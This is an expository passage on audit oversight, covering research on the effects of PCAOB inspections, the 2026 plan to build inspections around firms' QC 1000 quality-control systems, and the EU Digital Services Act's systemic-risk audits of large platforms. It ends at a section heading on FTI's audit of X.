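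Suppose auditors in one country give going concern warnings to 4% of their clients before inspections begin and 7% afterwards. In a similar country without inspections, the share rises from 4% to 5% over the same years. Researchers subtract the second rise from the first and attribute the remaining two percentage points to inspection. This method, called difference-in-differences, assumes that the share would have risen equally in both countries without inspections. Researchers can't observe that directly, so they check whether the two countries had similar trends before inspections began.

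The method is hard to use in the United States because every auditor of a listed company came under inspection, most of them while other parts of the Sarbanes-Oxley Act were taking effect. So much of the best evidence comes from abroad.

### Countries that kept inspectors out

A foreign firm that audits a company listed in the United States must also accept PCAOB inspection, but inspectors need the host government's cooperation to visit. KPMG's Canadian firm had its first full inspection in April 2005, while Australia did not sign an agreement until July 2007. Several European governments refused to cooperate for years, mostly because of concerns about confidentiality. *PCAOB international inspections* (2022), a review of the programme, counts 25 jurisdictions whose regulators had cooperative arrangements with the board.

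China resisted PCAOB inspections the longest, arguing that audit files could contain state secrets and that foreign inspections on Chinese soil would infringe its sovereignty. The PCAOB answered that it should be able to inspect the auditors of any company that raises money from American investors. In 2020 Congress passed the Holding Foreign Companies Accountable Act, which required the SEC to ban trading in a company's shares if the PCAOB could not inspect its auditor for three years in a row.

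In August 2022, with that deadline approaching, the PCAOB and the Chinese authorities signed an agreement that let inspectors choose which firms and audits to inspect, see complete workpapers and interview staff. Inspectors worked in Hong Kong that autumn, and in December the board announced that it had full access. Its first reports, in May 2023, listed Part I.A deficiencies in seven of the eight audits reviewed at KPMG's mainland firm and PwC's Hong Kong firm. Eight audits are too few to show that the lack of inspections had made Chinese audits worse, and first inspections often find deficiencies elsewhere too.

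The main studies predate the agreement and use the earlier refusals to admit inspectors. In *Does PCAOB inspection access improve audit quality?* (2016), Phillip Lamoreaux compared auditors of SEC-registered foreign companies in countries that admitted inspectors with those in countries that did not. The auditors open to inspection issued more going concern opinions and reported more material weaknesses in internal control. Their clients also engaged in less earnings management, the use of accounting choices to shape reported profits. The two groups had shown no observable difference before the inspection programme began, and the gap appeared whether or not a country had its own audit regulator.

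Governments did not refuse inspectors at random, so something else about those countries could have changed at the same time. Auditors might also have issued more warnings because they became more cautious rather than better at judging. Caution is a harder way to explain the fall in earnings management, though researchers can only estimate that fall from the accounts.

There is evidence that inspections also improved audits that the PCAOB cannot inspect. *Does the PCAOB international inspection program improve audit quality...?* (Fung, Raman and Zhu, 2017) looked at companies in 55 countries that were not listed in the United States but shared an auditor with companies that were. The PCAOB had no authority over these audits, yet their quality improved after the auditor's first inspection. The firms had apparently changed how they worked in general, which a regulator needs if it reads only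 a few dozen files.

### Whether investors and lenders respond

In *Public Audit Oversight and Reporting Credibility* (2019), Gipper, Leuz and Maffett tested whether investors came to trust company accounts more. A company's share price moves when it reports earnings above or below analysts' forecasts, and it should move further if investors believe the figures.

The study followed 4,289 companies with American auditors as the PCAOB introduced inspections, starting with limited ones at the Big Four in 2003 and moving to full ones at all large firms in 2004. It compared them with 579 US-listed companies whose foreign auditors were not yet open to inspection. Before inspections, an earnings surprise of 1% moved the share prices of the American-audited companies by about 3.7% over three days. Such studies usually measure the surprise against the share price, so 1% is a large one. Once inspections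 began, the response rose to about 4.4%, an increase of almost a fifth, after adjusting for changes at the comparison companies.

The timing is consistent with inspections having increased the response. The response had not clearly changed when inspectors finished the limited inspections of 2003. It had grown slightly by the time the reports on those inspections came out, and it grew more after the first full inspections.

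The effect was stronger at companies exempt from the Sarbanes-Oxley Act's requirement that auditors report on internal control, which is evidence against the rest of the Act as the explanation. The effect wasn't concentrated among former clients of Arthur Andersen, the companies with the most trust to win back. Gipper and colleagues also compared small American audit firms with one another. They didn't need foreign companies for this comparison because the PCAOB had spread the firms' first inspections over three years. There were only 1,338 yearly observations, but the result was in the same direction.

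This is good evidence that public oversight made investors trust accounts more, but weaker evidence that the accounts deserved more trust, because investors cannot see the audits. Two of the three researchers had worked with the PCAOB, Gipper as a research fellow and Leuz as an economic adviser.

In *Real Effects of Financial Reporting Quality and Credibility* (2015), an early draft, Nemit Shroff of MIT studied whether greater credibility helps companies raise money. He matched foreign companies that no American regulator oversaw, but whose auditor the PCAOB had inspected, with companies in the same country whose auditors had no SEC-registered clients. Each inspection report was published an average of 863 days after the inspection, so he could separate the effect of better accounts from the effect of telling people about them. The accounts improved soon after the inspection, but borrowing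 and investment did not change until the report was public.

The published version, *Real Effects of PCAOB International Inspections* (Shroff 2019), concentrates on auditors whose inspection reports listed no deficiencies. Their clients raised additional outside capital worth 1.4% of their assets and increased investment by 0.5% of assets. For a company with $500 million in assets, that is $7 million of additional capital and $2.5 million of additional investment. The effects were larger for companies short of finance and in countries where no local regulator inspected auditors. Shroff warned in the draft that effects in the United States would probably be smaller.

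These results complicate the case for keeping criticisms of a firm's quality control secret. If lenders respond only to what they can read, a firm's clients may gain little when it improves in private. *Regulatory oversight and auditor market share* (Aobdia and Shroff, 2017) found that auditors also benefit from publication, with inspected foreign auditors gaining 4% to 6% market share from competitors once their reports were public.

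Inspections may also cause harm that none of these measures would detect. *Costs of Public Auditor Oversight* (Lamoreaux, Myers and Snow, 2024) uses the same uneven access abroad to study "real" earnings management, in which managers change the business itself to reach a profit target. If a stricter auditor stops a manager from adjusting the books, the manager might cut research spending instead, which would leave the company worse off even though its accounts were accurate.

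### When inspectors looked harder at internal controls

The best American evidence comes from 2010, when the PCAOB told inspectors to concentrate on the audit of companies' internal controls. An auditor that finds a material weakness in those controls must issue an adverse opinion on them. The share of Big Four clients receiving one had fallen from 10.0% in 2005 to 1.9% in 2010. Controls might have improved, but the rate also fell from 19.9% to 3.8% among clients whose accounts for the year later needed correcting, and those clients presumably had weak controls.

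DeFond and Lennox (2015), in *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?*, examined 13,933 internal control opinions on accounts for 2010 to 2013. They compared each audit firm's opinions after harsher and milder inspection reports, allowing for lasting differences between firms and for changes that affected everyone in a given year. Moving from the 10th to the 90th percentile in the rate of internal control deficiencies in these reports raised the chance of an adverse opinion, a finding that a company's controls were inadequate, from 2.0% to 5.2%.

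DeFond and Lennox tested whether this result came from firms issuing adverse opinions defensively, and their evidence suggests it did not. After critical reports, auditors became more likely to issue adverse opinions to companies whose accounts were in fact misstated. Firms that had issued more adverse opinions did not get better inspection reports afterwards, so they had little to gain from issuing them to impress inspectors. Audit fees also rose, as they would if firms were doing more work, although the rise was statistically clear only at firms large enough to be inspected annually.

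The published version, *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Quality of Internal Control Audits?* (2017), reached the same conclusions. According to its introduction, earlier research had generally found little evidence of better audits in the United States. The study is more persuasive than a simple count of warnings because it checks the warnings against later corrections. But the improvement started from a very low level. In 2013 the Big Four still issued adverse opinions to only 9.0% of the clients whose accounts later needed correcting, so they missed or excused the weakness at about ten companies for every one they reported.

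### When inspections made estimates worse

A bank has to judge how large its allowance for bad loans should be, and later losses show roughly how good that judgement was. *Do PCAOB Inspections Improve the Accuracy of Accounting Estimates?* (Stuber and Hogan, 2021) used this to test whether inspections led to more accurate accounts. It found that where inspectors had reported more deficiencies in the auditing of loan losses, the allowances at public companies became more conservative and less accurate.

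Suppose a bank will lose $20 million on its loans and its managers propose an allowance of $21 million. An auditor worried about inspection might press for $28 million, because inspectors seem less likely to object to an allowance that looks too cautious. The bank then reports $8 million less profit than it should, and the auditor has a file that is easier to defend. Auditors did not respond this way in audits of private companies, which the PCAOB does not inspect, so it is more likely that the inspections caused the change.

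GAO cited this study when it argued that the SEC should have examined the inspection programme sooner. GAO also pointed out that banks have since changed how they account for loan losses. Banks recognised losses later under the old method, and the effect could differ in size or even direction under the new one.

The result fits only half of Arruñada's argument about box-checking. He also expects auditors to protect themselves from inspectors, but the auditor in his example waits for proof and recognises losses too late. The auditors in Stuber and Hogan's study erred towards recognising too much. The direction of the error may depend on what inspectors have recently criticised.

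The loan-loss study is compatible with the better results on internal controls. An auditor who has not tested a control can correct that by testing it, and the test may uncover a real weakness. But more paperwork does not necessarily make an uncertain estimate more accurate, and the auditor may settle for the number that is easiest to defend.

### How auditors and inspectors describe the process

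*US Auditors' Perceptions of the PCAOB Inspection Process* (Johnson, Keune and Winchel, 2019) reports the views of 20 experienced auditors. They said that wanting a clean inspection report had substantially changed their procedures and quality control. They regarded the PCAOB as powerful but did not much trust it, and they disputed how inspectors assessed audit risk and how much documentation they demanded. The paper concludes that the auditors complied more out of fear of enforcement than because they agreed with the board about what makes a good audit.

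Twenty volunteers cannot represent the profession, and people often disagree with whoever criticises their work. The PCAOB denies that its findings are differences of opinion and says it cites only failures to obtain enough evidence. There is also some reason to doubt firms that object strongly. *A multi-method analysis of the PCAOB's relationship with the audit profession* studied the letters that large firms wrote in reply to early inspection reports. Firms that wrote more hostile letters were more likely to have later findings that led a client to correct its accounts, and to have criticisms of their quality control published.

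Inspectors give a more favourable account of their influence. *Insights into auditor public oversight boards* surveyed 170 inspectors from 20 countries. Of these, 78% thought auditors frequently or very frequently adjusted their procedures in response to inspections, and 69% thought auditors adjusted their quality control systems that often. Inspectors have an obvious interest in believing this, but the auditors interviewed by Johnson and colleagues agreed that their work had changed, and the disagreement is about whether it improved.

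### Judging the process or the outcome

Inspectors mostly judge how auditors reached an opinion, not whether it was right. In the inspection reports that DeFond and Lennox examined, inspectors never criticised a firm for failing to issue an adverse opinion. They criticised the auditor's testing or how the auditor had weighed a weakness it found.

A serious drawback of judging auditors by outcome is that it can penalize them for sensible investigations. In experiments published in 2016, Joseph Brazel and colleagues asked people who evaluate auditors to rate a junior who had noticed something odd and spent extra time investigating it. Evaluators gave lower ratings when the investigation found no misstatement, even though the decision to investigate was equally sensible in both cases. An auditor who expects this treatment will learn to ignore small oddities, since most have innocent explanations.

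Judging the process should protect that auditor, as long as the inspector can recognise a sensible inquiry. If inspectors can tell only whether the file is complete, auditors will put their effort into the file, and the loan-loss study suggests that this happens at least sometimes. The experiments by Brazel and colleagues were about evaluation inside audit firms, so they do not show how a firm would respond if the PCAOB started judging it by outcomes.

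A different experiment tested the practice of choosing which audits to inspect based on risk. Participants in *How do Risk-Based Inspections Impact Auditor Behavior?* had several clients, and inspectors were more likely to select the riskier ones. The prospect of inspection made participants work harder only on the riskier clients. On the safer clients, they made worse decisions than participants who faced no inspections. The experimenter attributes this partly to anxiety.

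*Costs and Benefits of a Risk-Based PCAOB Inspection Regime* (2024) found similar evidence in real audits. Auditors with the least time and staff to spare paid too little attention to clients that inspectors were less likely to choose. So choosing audits by risk may make a disaster among supposedly safe clients slightly more likely. Such a disaster is also unlikely to be selected for inspection, with a chance of about 1% in the example of Hale. Selecting a larger share of audits at random would help with both problems.

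### What the usual measures capture

Researchers cannot observe audit quality directly, so they use substitutes. Each can change for reasons unrelated to the quality of audits.

| Measure | What it captures | What else could move it |
|---|---|---|
| Restatements | Errors that someone found and the company corrected | People searching less hard for errors |
| Audit fees | The price of the audit, which partly reflects hours worked | More paperwork, or less competition |
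| Market reactions | How far investors believe the accounts | Reassurance without better audits |
| Deficiency rates | Missing evidence in the parts of files that inspectors read | Stricter or more lenient inspectors |
| Going concern opinions | How auditors respond to clients in distress | Greater caution about all weak companies |

The first and fourth measures give very different impressions. The auditors' trade body tallied the results of 4,668 audits that the PCAOB inspected between 2009 and 2022, and NACD, the association of American company directors, published the figures. Inspectors found 1,451 of the audits deficient (31%), but only 37 of the 4,668 (0.8%) led to a major restatement. Inspectors cannot examine a company's books and so cannot confirm its accounts, which means the trade body goes too far when it concludes that inspections confirmed the audit opinion 99% of the time.

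Inspectors and researchers detect some of the same problems. Aobdia tested common research measures against the PCAOB's findings in 3,997 yearly observations of inspected companies. A restatement raised the probability of a Part I finding by 11%. Earnings that met or just beat zero, a common sign of manipulated earnings, raised it by 7%. However, studies that use different measures could easily reach different conclusions.

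Deficiency rates depend heavily on what inspectors look for. After the PCAOB told them to concentrate on internal controls, the share of Big Four audits with internal-control deficiencies rose from about 4% in 2010 to 33% in 2013. According to DeFond and Lennox's evidence, these audits were improving over the same period. GAO also warns that the PCAOB's sample is not random and is too small to estimate the rate for all audits or to compare years. That warning applies more to the modest changes between 2022 and 2024 than to the Big Four's fall to 8% in 2025, which was too large to be chance.

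Guo's *Audit quality following regulatory enforcement*, a study of how firms audit after penalties for exam cheating, cites a more recent criticism of going concern opinions as a measure of audit quality. In 2025 research, Clive Lennox and colleagues argue that these opinions reflect how an auditor responds to a client in distress and leave out most of the audit, such as the testing of controls and account balances. This criticism weakens only one of Lamoreaux's three results.

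Doxey, Mathews and colleagues (2025), in *The State of Audit Quality*, argue that audits are much better than deficiency rates suggest. They find that audit opinions are very rarely wrong, and contrast this with the 46% deficiency rate that a PCAOB chair had called unacceptable. The market value lost around the disclosure of material restatements is about 2.5 basis points of average annual market value, or $250 per $1 million invested. Audit committee members generally think well of their auditors.

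These are useful corrections to the idea that nearly half of audits fail. But restatements include only the errors that were discovered, and audit committees chose the auditors they are praising. The average loss can also be small even if a very large loss occurs once in a generation.

### Why none of them measures a disaster prevented

Congress created the PCAOB because of a few enormous failures, and nobody can count how many more inspections have prevented. Suppose that a failure on Enron's scale would occur in 5% of years without inspections and 2.5% of years with them. Inspections would then be a great success, but the chance of 20 years without such a failure would be 60% with them and 36% without them, so 20 quiet years would be only weak evidence that they worked. It would take about 115 consecutive quiet years to reach a record that was 20 times as likely with inspections as without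 them.

Studies of many companies avoid this problem by measuring common events, such as adverse opinions and reactions to earnings. A programme that improves these may also prevent disasters, if large failures come from the same weaknesses as small ones. Enron gives reason to doubt that they do, because restatements by Andersen's clients had not shown the firm to be worse than its main rivals.

Difference-in-differences can also miss failures that affect many companies at once, because it removes whatever happens to both inspected and uninspected companies. If every auditor overlooks the same danger, both groups suffer and the comparison shows no effect, however large the damage. Gipper and colleagues excluded financial years ending after June 2008 from their study of small audit firms to keep the financial crisis from distorting the results. That was the right choice for measuring the ordinary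 effect of inspections, but it also removed the years in which a widespread failure would have appeared.

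## The 2026 plan to inspect firms' quality control systems

The improvements researchers have measured came from inspections built around individual audits. Inspectors read a few dozen files and infer what is wrong with the firm. Demetrios Logothetis, the PCAOB's chair, wants inspectors to assess the firm's quality control system first, then use individual audits to check whether the system works as the firm says. File reviews would serve as "validation, rather than the core emphasis", Logothetis said in *Chairman Logothetis Delivers Remarks at Forum for Auditors of Small Businesses* in May 2026.

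The plan is based on QC 1000, the PCAOB's new standard for these systems. The standard is final and takes effect on December 15, 2026. The new way of inspecting is much less settled and so far consists of a strategic goal and some staff discussion papers.

### What QC 1000 asks of a firm

QC 1000 replaces standards that the accountants' professional body wrote decades ago, according to the Federal Register (2024). That was the same body whose peer reviews had passed Andersen. The new standard takes a firm through a yearly cycle. Suppose Hale, the imaginary firm with 1,000 audits a year, has been growing quickly:

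1. Hale sets objectives for its system. One is that partners have enough time to supervise their audits.
2. It identifies what could prevent this. Rapid growth might leave some partners with too many clients.
3. It responds to the risk, for example by barring partners from taking a new client once their planned hours reach a limit.
4. It monitors the response by checking partners' hours and reviewing some finished audits.
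5. It remedies what it finds. If three partners are over the limit, Hale moves some of their clients and works out why nobody stopped them earlier.
6. Once a year, it evaluates whether the whole system gives reasonable assurance that its audits meet the standards.
7. It reports the conclusion to the PCAOB on a form that the board keeps confidential.

Every later step depends on the second step. If Hale never considers that its partners might trust clients' spreadsheets too readily, it will have no response to that risk and nothing to monitor. Its system could then look complete while teams across the firm made the same mistake.

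### How the standard changed before it took effect

The PCAOB first consulted on the idea in 2019, proposed a standard in November 2022 and adopted it on May 13, 2024. The SEC approved it that September over the objections of Commissioner Hester Peirce. Peirce (2024) wrote that the SEC was "rushing an approval order out the door", and she expected firms to have serious trouble implementing the standard.

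Firms were originally due to comply with the standard from December 15, 2025, and to send the PCAOB their first reports by November 30, 2026 (Federal Register, 2025). In August 2025 the PCAOB postponed the standard by a year. Investor groups accepted the delay but warned the board against using it to make broader revisions (PCAOB, *Supplemental Request for Comment*, 2026).

The board issued that document on June 9, 2026, to propose amendments that would mostly relax the standard. Many firms wanted the PCAOB to adopt the international standard on quality management, or at least move much closer to it. The board moved only partway toward it, arguing that American law and the board's duty to investors justified some differences. It adopted the changes on September 9 (PCAOB, 2026), and the SEC approved them on November 2. The effective date did not move again, as Prickett (2026) confirmed in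 *QC 1000 amendments approved a month before new accounting quality regulation*.

The main changes are:

- Firms that do no work under PCAOB standards no longer have to design a system. This had been one of Peirce's objections.
- Firms can choose the date of their annual evaluation, which had been fixed at September 30.
- In deciding whether its system has a deficiency, a firm can take into account other safeguards against the same risk.
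- A firm that finds a fault in one audit has to look for similar faults elsewhere only if the fault caused, or could cause, a wrong conclusion or an opinion without enough evidence.
- Firms must keep records of the system for five years instead of seven.
- The largest firms no longer need an outside check on how they evaluate their systems.

Most of these savings are reasonable, but the limit on searching for similar faults could weaken the standard. Suppose a Hale team forgets to check a client's spreadsheet, but its other tests happen to support the figure. Hale might call the mistake harmless and not search for it elsewhere, even though other teams made the same mistake and had no other tests to support their figures. The words "could cause" may still oblige Hale to search, so a lot depends on how inspectors read them.

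### The outside check that the board removed

The 2024 version required each firm that audited more than 100 companies to appoint at least one independent person to evaluate the firm's main judgements about its own quality control. There were 13 such firms, according to a statement by the SEC's chair at the time (Gensler, 2024). The SEC's *Modernizing Audit Firm Quality Control Standards* defended the idea as "a second pair of impartial eyes".

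Audit firms and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce objected that the 2022 proposal had given no warning of such a requirement, and some firms said they could not find qualified people. Logothetis had a better objection, which Soyoung Ho reported in *PCAOB scales back quality control standard following audit firm criticism*. The firm would choose, pay and evaluate the reviewer and could remove them, so the reviewer would have good reason not to challenge the firm. A real safeguard would need someone else to control the appointment, which he thought would be difficult to arrange at private firms. Investors and audit committees could still ask for an independent review if they thought it worth the cost.

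Jeffrey Mahoney, general counsel of the Council of Institutional Investors, asked the board to keep some form of independent challenge. He argued that the board had overstated the cost by basing it on the pay of S&P 500 directors, although the reviewer's job was much narrower. He also thought the board had overlooked a new benefit of independent challenge, because private equity investors have been buying into accounting firms, which may increase the pressure on those firms to put profit first.

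George Botic, the only member left from the previous board, voted for the amendments as a whole but was disappointed by this one. The board had considered keeping the requirement for firms with more than 500 listed clients, which would have covered just five firms. Botic doubted the cost would have been significant for them.

Logothetis is right about the conflict of interest, which also weakened peer review before 2002. But his argument is at least as good a reason to change who appoints the reviewer as to have no reviewer. The PCAOB could have appointed one from an approved list and charged the firm for the review, at least for the five largest firms. Without a required reviewer, PCAOB inspectors are the only outsiders with a duty to question a firm's evaluation of itself.

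### The case for starting with the system

Logothetis made his fullest argument in June 2026. Inspectors choose a sample of audits that is not statistically representative, and they do relatively little direct testing of the quality control system behind those audits. Yet Logothetis argued that "audit quality is produced by systems, not by isolated engagements", and cited Andersen's failure to enforce the right accounting answer. If inspectors get Hale to fix a firm-wide defect, they also protect the clients whose audits nobody will inspect.

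In April he had compared the PCAOB to the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American airlines. According to Soyoung Ho's report of the meeting, he said the FAA examines an airline's maintenance records and internal processes, rather than selecting 30 or 55 aircraft out of 1,000 flights and handing passengers a report on each at the door. Passengers assume the airline has trained its pilots, and he wants the PCAOB to prevent audit failures the way the FAA prevents crashes.

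The comparison explains why a regulator would look at the whole organisation, but it leaves out that FAA inspectors also examine individual aircraft and ride in cockpits. Nobody can hide an airliner crash either, so the FAA soon learns when an airline's system has failed badly. A bad audit can go unnoticed for years, or forever if the company's accounts happen to be right. Without file reviews, the PCAOB would be much less likely to learn that a firm's system was failing.

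Logothetis also said that audit firms have a natural incentive to do good work, because otherwise "they will be out of business". BF Borgers is a counterexample, since it kept growing despite years of bad inspection results.

His other example was Coca-Cola, his last client at Ernst & Young. The company operates worldwide, so the riskiest part of its accounts was the provision for income tax. His most important job as the partner in charge was to get a first-rate tax specialist to confirm that figure. He said an inspector who examined Coca-Cola's inventory instead would learn nothing useful.

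This is a good argument for where inspectors should spend most of their time, but a less convincing one for ignoring everything else. Logothetis was confident about the other areas partly because Coca-Cola had sophisticated staff and EY had audited it for 100 years, but long familiarity can also stop an auditor from asking basic questions. If inspectors always went to the tax provision, the audit team would know which part of the file to perfect. In June he said firms should not be able to anticipate where inspectors will look, so inspectors should sometimes open the inventory file too.

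### Two warnings from inside the board

Christina Ho, then a board member, criticized the PCAOB's methods in a 2025 speech that the PCAOB published as *Audit Regulations 2025 & Beyond*. She said the board treated audit quality as compliance with its standards. Under this "check-the-box" approach, she said, any box that inspectors could not check was a problem, no matter how reliable the audit opinion was. She argued that someone building a house would care about how the builders worked, but would care most about whether the house was safe and durable.

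She gave the example of a firm that uses AI to test all of a company's journal entries instead of a sample, which should be an improvement. But if inspectors have no clear standard for such evidence, they may ask for so much detail about the AI model that the firm goes back to sampling. She also complained that inspection reports did not show how severe each deficiency was. By her count, about 27% of the board's enforcement orders from January 2022 to March 2025 were for "traffic violations", such as filing forms late.

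Inspectors do need to ask whether an AI tool works, since a faulty one could miss the same error in every entry it tests. Her complaint about severity is fairer, and the staff's new proposals address it. But the plan deals with only part of her criticism. She thought the board's standards were pushing firms towards box-checking, and she listed QC 1000, the standard Logothetis wants to build inspections around, among the new rules that would take up smaller firms' time.

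Botic gave the other warning on May 15, 2026, in a speech the PCAOB published as *Confidence in the Capital Markets*. He supported more attention to quality control but was hesitant to move entirely away from reviews of individual audits before considering whether they had been "the biggest driver of improvements to audit quality".

Botic used to run the inspection programme, so he may be inclined to defend it, but his caution is well founded. The studies that found better audits after inspections all tested the existing method, in which inspectors review both audit files and firms' quality control. We therefore cannot tell from these studies whether the file reviews caused the improvement, and we know even less about what would happen if file reviews became secondary. The PCAOB could find out by trying the new approach at some annually inspected firms first and comparing the results.

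### What the advisory council has done

The PCAOB announced an Inspections Modernization Council on May 28, 2026, to advise on the redesign. It has up to 12 unpaid members and an 18-month term, with most of the work due by September 30, according to Bramwell (2026), *PCAOB Establishes Inspections Modernization Council*. More than 100 people applied. The members the PCAOB named, none of whom works for a Big Four firm, include people from Grant Thornton, Forvis Mazars, Ford, an international investors' network and the Canadian regulator that stopped BF Borgers.

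The council met in July and August. On August 24 the PCAOB (2026) posted four papers that its staff had prepared for the meetings. Deloitte's *PCAOB Shares Discussion Materials Related to Inspection Modernization Council's Summer 2026 Meetings* (2026) lists them as a presentation, a sample inspection report, draft guidance on fixing quality control problems and an analysis of past fixes. The board authorised their release but has not adopted anything in them.

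In the presentation, the PCAOB staff suggest that inspectors begin by rating each firm's risk. They would consider the firm's clients, leadership, pay and own quality control results, along with outside evidence such as lawsuits and short sellers' reports. The rating would determine how much inspectors test. The table shows how many audits inspectors would choose at random and review in the traditional way.

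| How often inspectors visit | Firm rated lower risk | Firm rated higher risk |
|---|---|---|
| Every year | 10–25 audits | 25–60 audits |
| Every three years | 1–5 audits | 1–10 audits |

Inspectors would also select some audits for their risk and others to test "key controls", probably including those over partners' workloads, independence, client acceptance and the use of AI.

The random samples are the most promising part of the plan. Inspectors now choose only 12 audits at random at each Big Four firm, so larger samples could give a much better idea of the quality of a firm's ordinary audits. The plan's sample sizes are only illustrative, though, and staff also asked the council whether to choose audits mainly by risk or at random.

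A sample at the lower end of the range would be too small to test whether a firm deserved its low-risk rating. If 20% of Hale's audits were deficient, a random sample of ten would have an 11% chance (0.8¹⁰) of including no deficient audits. With a sample of 25, the chance would be 0.4%. A clean result from ten audits might then help Hale keep its low-risk rating, which would keep its next sample small too.

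Staff would also replace the current categories of findings with a scale. The worst grade for an audit would be "Audit Failure / Not Independent", followed by "Improvement Required" and "No / Limited Improvement Required". This should help readers tell a serious failure from a minor one. But some findings that now count as Part I.A deficiencies would fall into the middle grade because other evidence in the file made up for the gap. The number of audit failures would therefore not be comparable with earlier deficiency rates, and a fall in the first year would be very little evidence that audits had improved.

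One of the amendments to QC 1000 has made the redesign harder because firms can choose different dates for evaluating their systems. In the staff's example, an inspection cycle ends on August 31. A firm that evaluates its system as of March 31 files its report by May 30, in time for inspectors to use it. A firm that chooses September 30 files by November 29, so inspectors can use its report only in the next inspection. Staff are considering whether to issue the public and non-public parts of inspection reports on different dates.

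The PCAOB's own technology may also slow the change. About 90% of its registration and inspection data is in unstructured Word and Excel files, according to Starling Insights' *Modernizing US PCAOB Audit Inspections* (2026), though staff have begun small trials of AI.

The plan's direction seems settled, though its details are not. The PCAOB's *Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan Goals and Objectives* (2026) commits the board to "a quality control-focused approach". The Center for Audit Quality, the auditors' trade body, supported the plan in its *Comment Letter to the PCAOB on Draft 2026-2030 Strategic Plan* (2026). The board approved a final strategic plan and its 2027 budget on November 19, according to the PCAOB's *All Updates and News Releases* (2026). That page lists no recommendations from the council between September 9 and November 19.

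### A second layer of box-checking

Reviewing systems could easily make box-checking worse. Under QC 1000, Hale has a second set of files to perfect, showing that it identified its risks, responded to them and monitored the responses. Michael Power described the same problem in schools.

An inspector who asked only whether Deloitte had assigned a special review partner to Adelphia would have passed the firm's quality control system. Similarly, an inspector could confirm that every Hale partner's recorded hours were below the limit without learning that partners were recording fewer hours than they worked.

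The plan's success depends on how inspectors use individual audits to validate the system. If they open a file only to confirm that the second reviewer signed it, the inspection will itself be box-checking. They need to judge whether the audit was any good, especially where the system gave no warning. A poor audit that passed every control is the best evidence that the controls don't work, and inspectors can find it only by reviewing the audit itself. Botic was concerned that the new file reviews might have a "potentially narrow purpose", and the main danger of narrow reviews is that they would miss such audits.

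System reviews would work best on facts that are hard to falsify. BF Borgers could fake its workpapers, but it could not easily hide that one partner was responsible for 147 audits in a year. Inspectors could have acted on that workload without proving that any single audit was bad. The staff's list of risk factors includes several facts of this kind, such as staff turnover, partners' experience and the number of staff per partner.

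The UK's FRC has also been giving more weight to firms' quality management systems in its supervision. British firms have worked under the international standard, which influenced QC 1000, since December 2022, so the FRC has had several years to see how such systems work. Its public reports on the largest firms discuss weaknesses in their systems alongside the results of its file reviews, so readers can see when a firm's system looks good but its audits do not. In the United States, by contrast, criticisms of a firm's system would still be secret at first. If inspections shift towards quality control and the law stays the same, more of what inspectors learn may go into the part of the report that investors can't read.

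### Relying on the firm's own judgement

PCAOB staff suggest that, for lower-risk firms the board inspects every year, it could rely partly on the firm's own tests of its controls and repeat only some of those tests. They also asked the council whether independent testing was necessary. Less independent testing would be cheaper, and the PCAOB has less money than it used to. The Financial Times reported in May 2026 that the board was weighing deep cuts (cited by Kramer on the CLS Blue Sky Blog).

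At KPMG, the national office responsible for audit quality also reworked the files, so an inspector relying on the firm's internal monitoring would have been relying on the people behind the deception. Inspectors who repeat some of a firm's tests should therefore choose which ones themselves, and not tell the firm in advance.

Logothetis also wants inspectors to start from the firm's own ratings of its clients when deciding which clients and accounts need most scrutiny, according to Bloomberg Law's *US Audit Board Chair Pledges to Modernize Inspections Program* (2026). The ratings are useful because the firm knows its clients far better than any inspector does, but they are least reliable in the cases that matter most. If Hale's auditors missed an enormous fraud, it may well be because they thought the client was safe.

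In the earlier example, inspectors had a 70% chance of rating Hale's disastrous audit as high risk, which gave them about a 16% chance of picking it. Suppose they used Hale's ratings instead, and Hale had only a 30% chance of rating this audit as high risk. If inspectors again chose 44 of the 200 audits rated high risk and 11 of the rest, their chance of picking the disastrous one would fall to about 8%. If Hale had only a 10% chance of rating it as high risk, their chance would fall to 3%, below the 5.5% chance from a lottery.

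A firm might also start rating clients lower if it knew that high ratings attracted inspectors. It could do this without conscious dishonesty, since many of these ratings are close calls.

Logothetis said inspectors would add their own knowledge of each industry to the firm's ratings and tell the firm when they disagreed. This check could be the most valuable part of the exercise if inspectors rated the clients before seeing the firm's list. They could then concentrate on clients that they considered risky and the firm did not, and select others at random to look for risks that both had missed.

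## The European Union's audits of systemic risk on large online platforms

The European Union's Digital Services Act (DSA) requires audits of systemic risk at the largest online platforms. These platforms must assess the dangers they pose to the public, reduce them, and pay an independent auditor to check that they have done so. By contrast, a clean opinion on a bank's accounts does not cover the harm that the bank's failure could do to others.

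### What platforms and auditors must do

The strictest rules apply to services whose monthly users make up at least 10% of the EU's population, about 45 million people. The European Commission, the EU's executive, decides which services qualify and enforces these rules. Its list includes Facebook, TikTok, AliExpress and Pornhub. In August 2026 the Commission added ChatGPT as a search engine (Peers 2026, *Digital Services Act*).

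Three of the Act's articles matter most here:

- **Article 34** requires a platform to assess the systemic risks that arise from how its service is built and used, as Rijo (2026) explains in *Explaining systemic risk*. They include the spread of illegal content and harm to children, elections and public health. The platform must do this every year, and also before launching any feature likely to have a critical impact on those risks.
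- **Article 35** requires the platform to reduce the risks it has found.
- **Article 37** requires an independent audit every year. If the result is not fully positive, the auditor must recommend improvements. The platform has to publish the audit report and respond to the recommendations.

Platforms that break the rules face fines of up to 6% of their worldwide annual turnover, according to Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act*.

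The European Commission's *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2024/436* (2024) sets out the detailed rules for auditors. Auditors need reasonable assurance, the same standard as in a financial audit. They first judge the audit risk, then choose their methods and reach a separate conclusion on each duty, according to the explanatory memorandum in the Council of the European Union's *Cover Note* (2023). A conclusion can be positive, positive with comments (the platform complies but could improve) or negative. One negative conclusion is normally enough to make the overall opinion negative.

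The auditor has a right to all relevant data, including data about the platform's algorithms. If the auditor's analysis leaves reasonable doubt about whether the platform complies, the auditor must also run tests.

For Article 34, the auditor must judge whether the platform "diligently" identified, analysed and assessed its risks. *Shortcomings of the first DSA Audits* (Holznagel, 2025) points out that the regulation's other details mostly concern how the platform carried out its assessment. An auditor can therefore read the duty narrowly or broadly. Suppose a video platform rates the risk of recommending self-harm videos to teenagers as 2 out of 5. On a narrow reading, the auditor checks that the platform has a scoring scale, that a manager approved the 2 and that someone wrote down the reasons. On a broad reading, the auditor might also create accounts posing as 14-year-olds and count the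 self-harm videos that appear, which could show that the score should have been 4.

### FTI's audit of X

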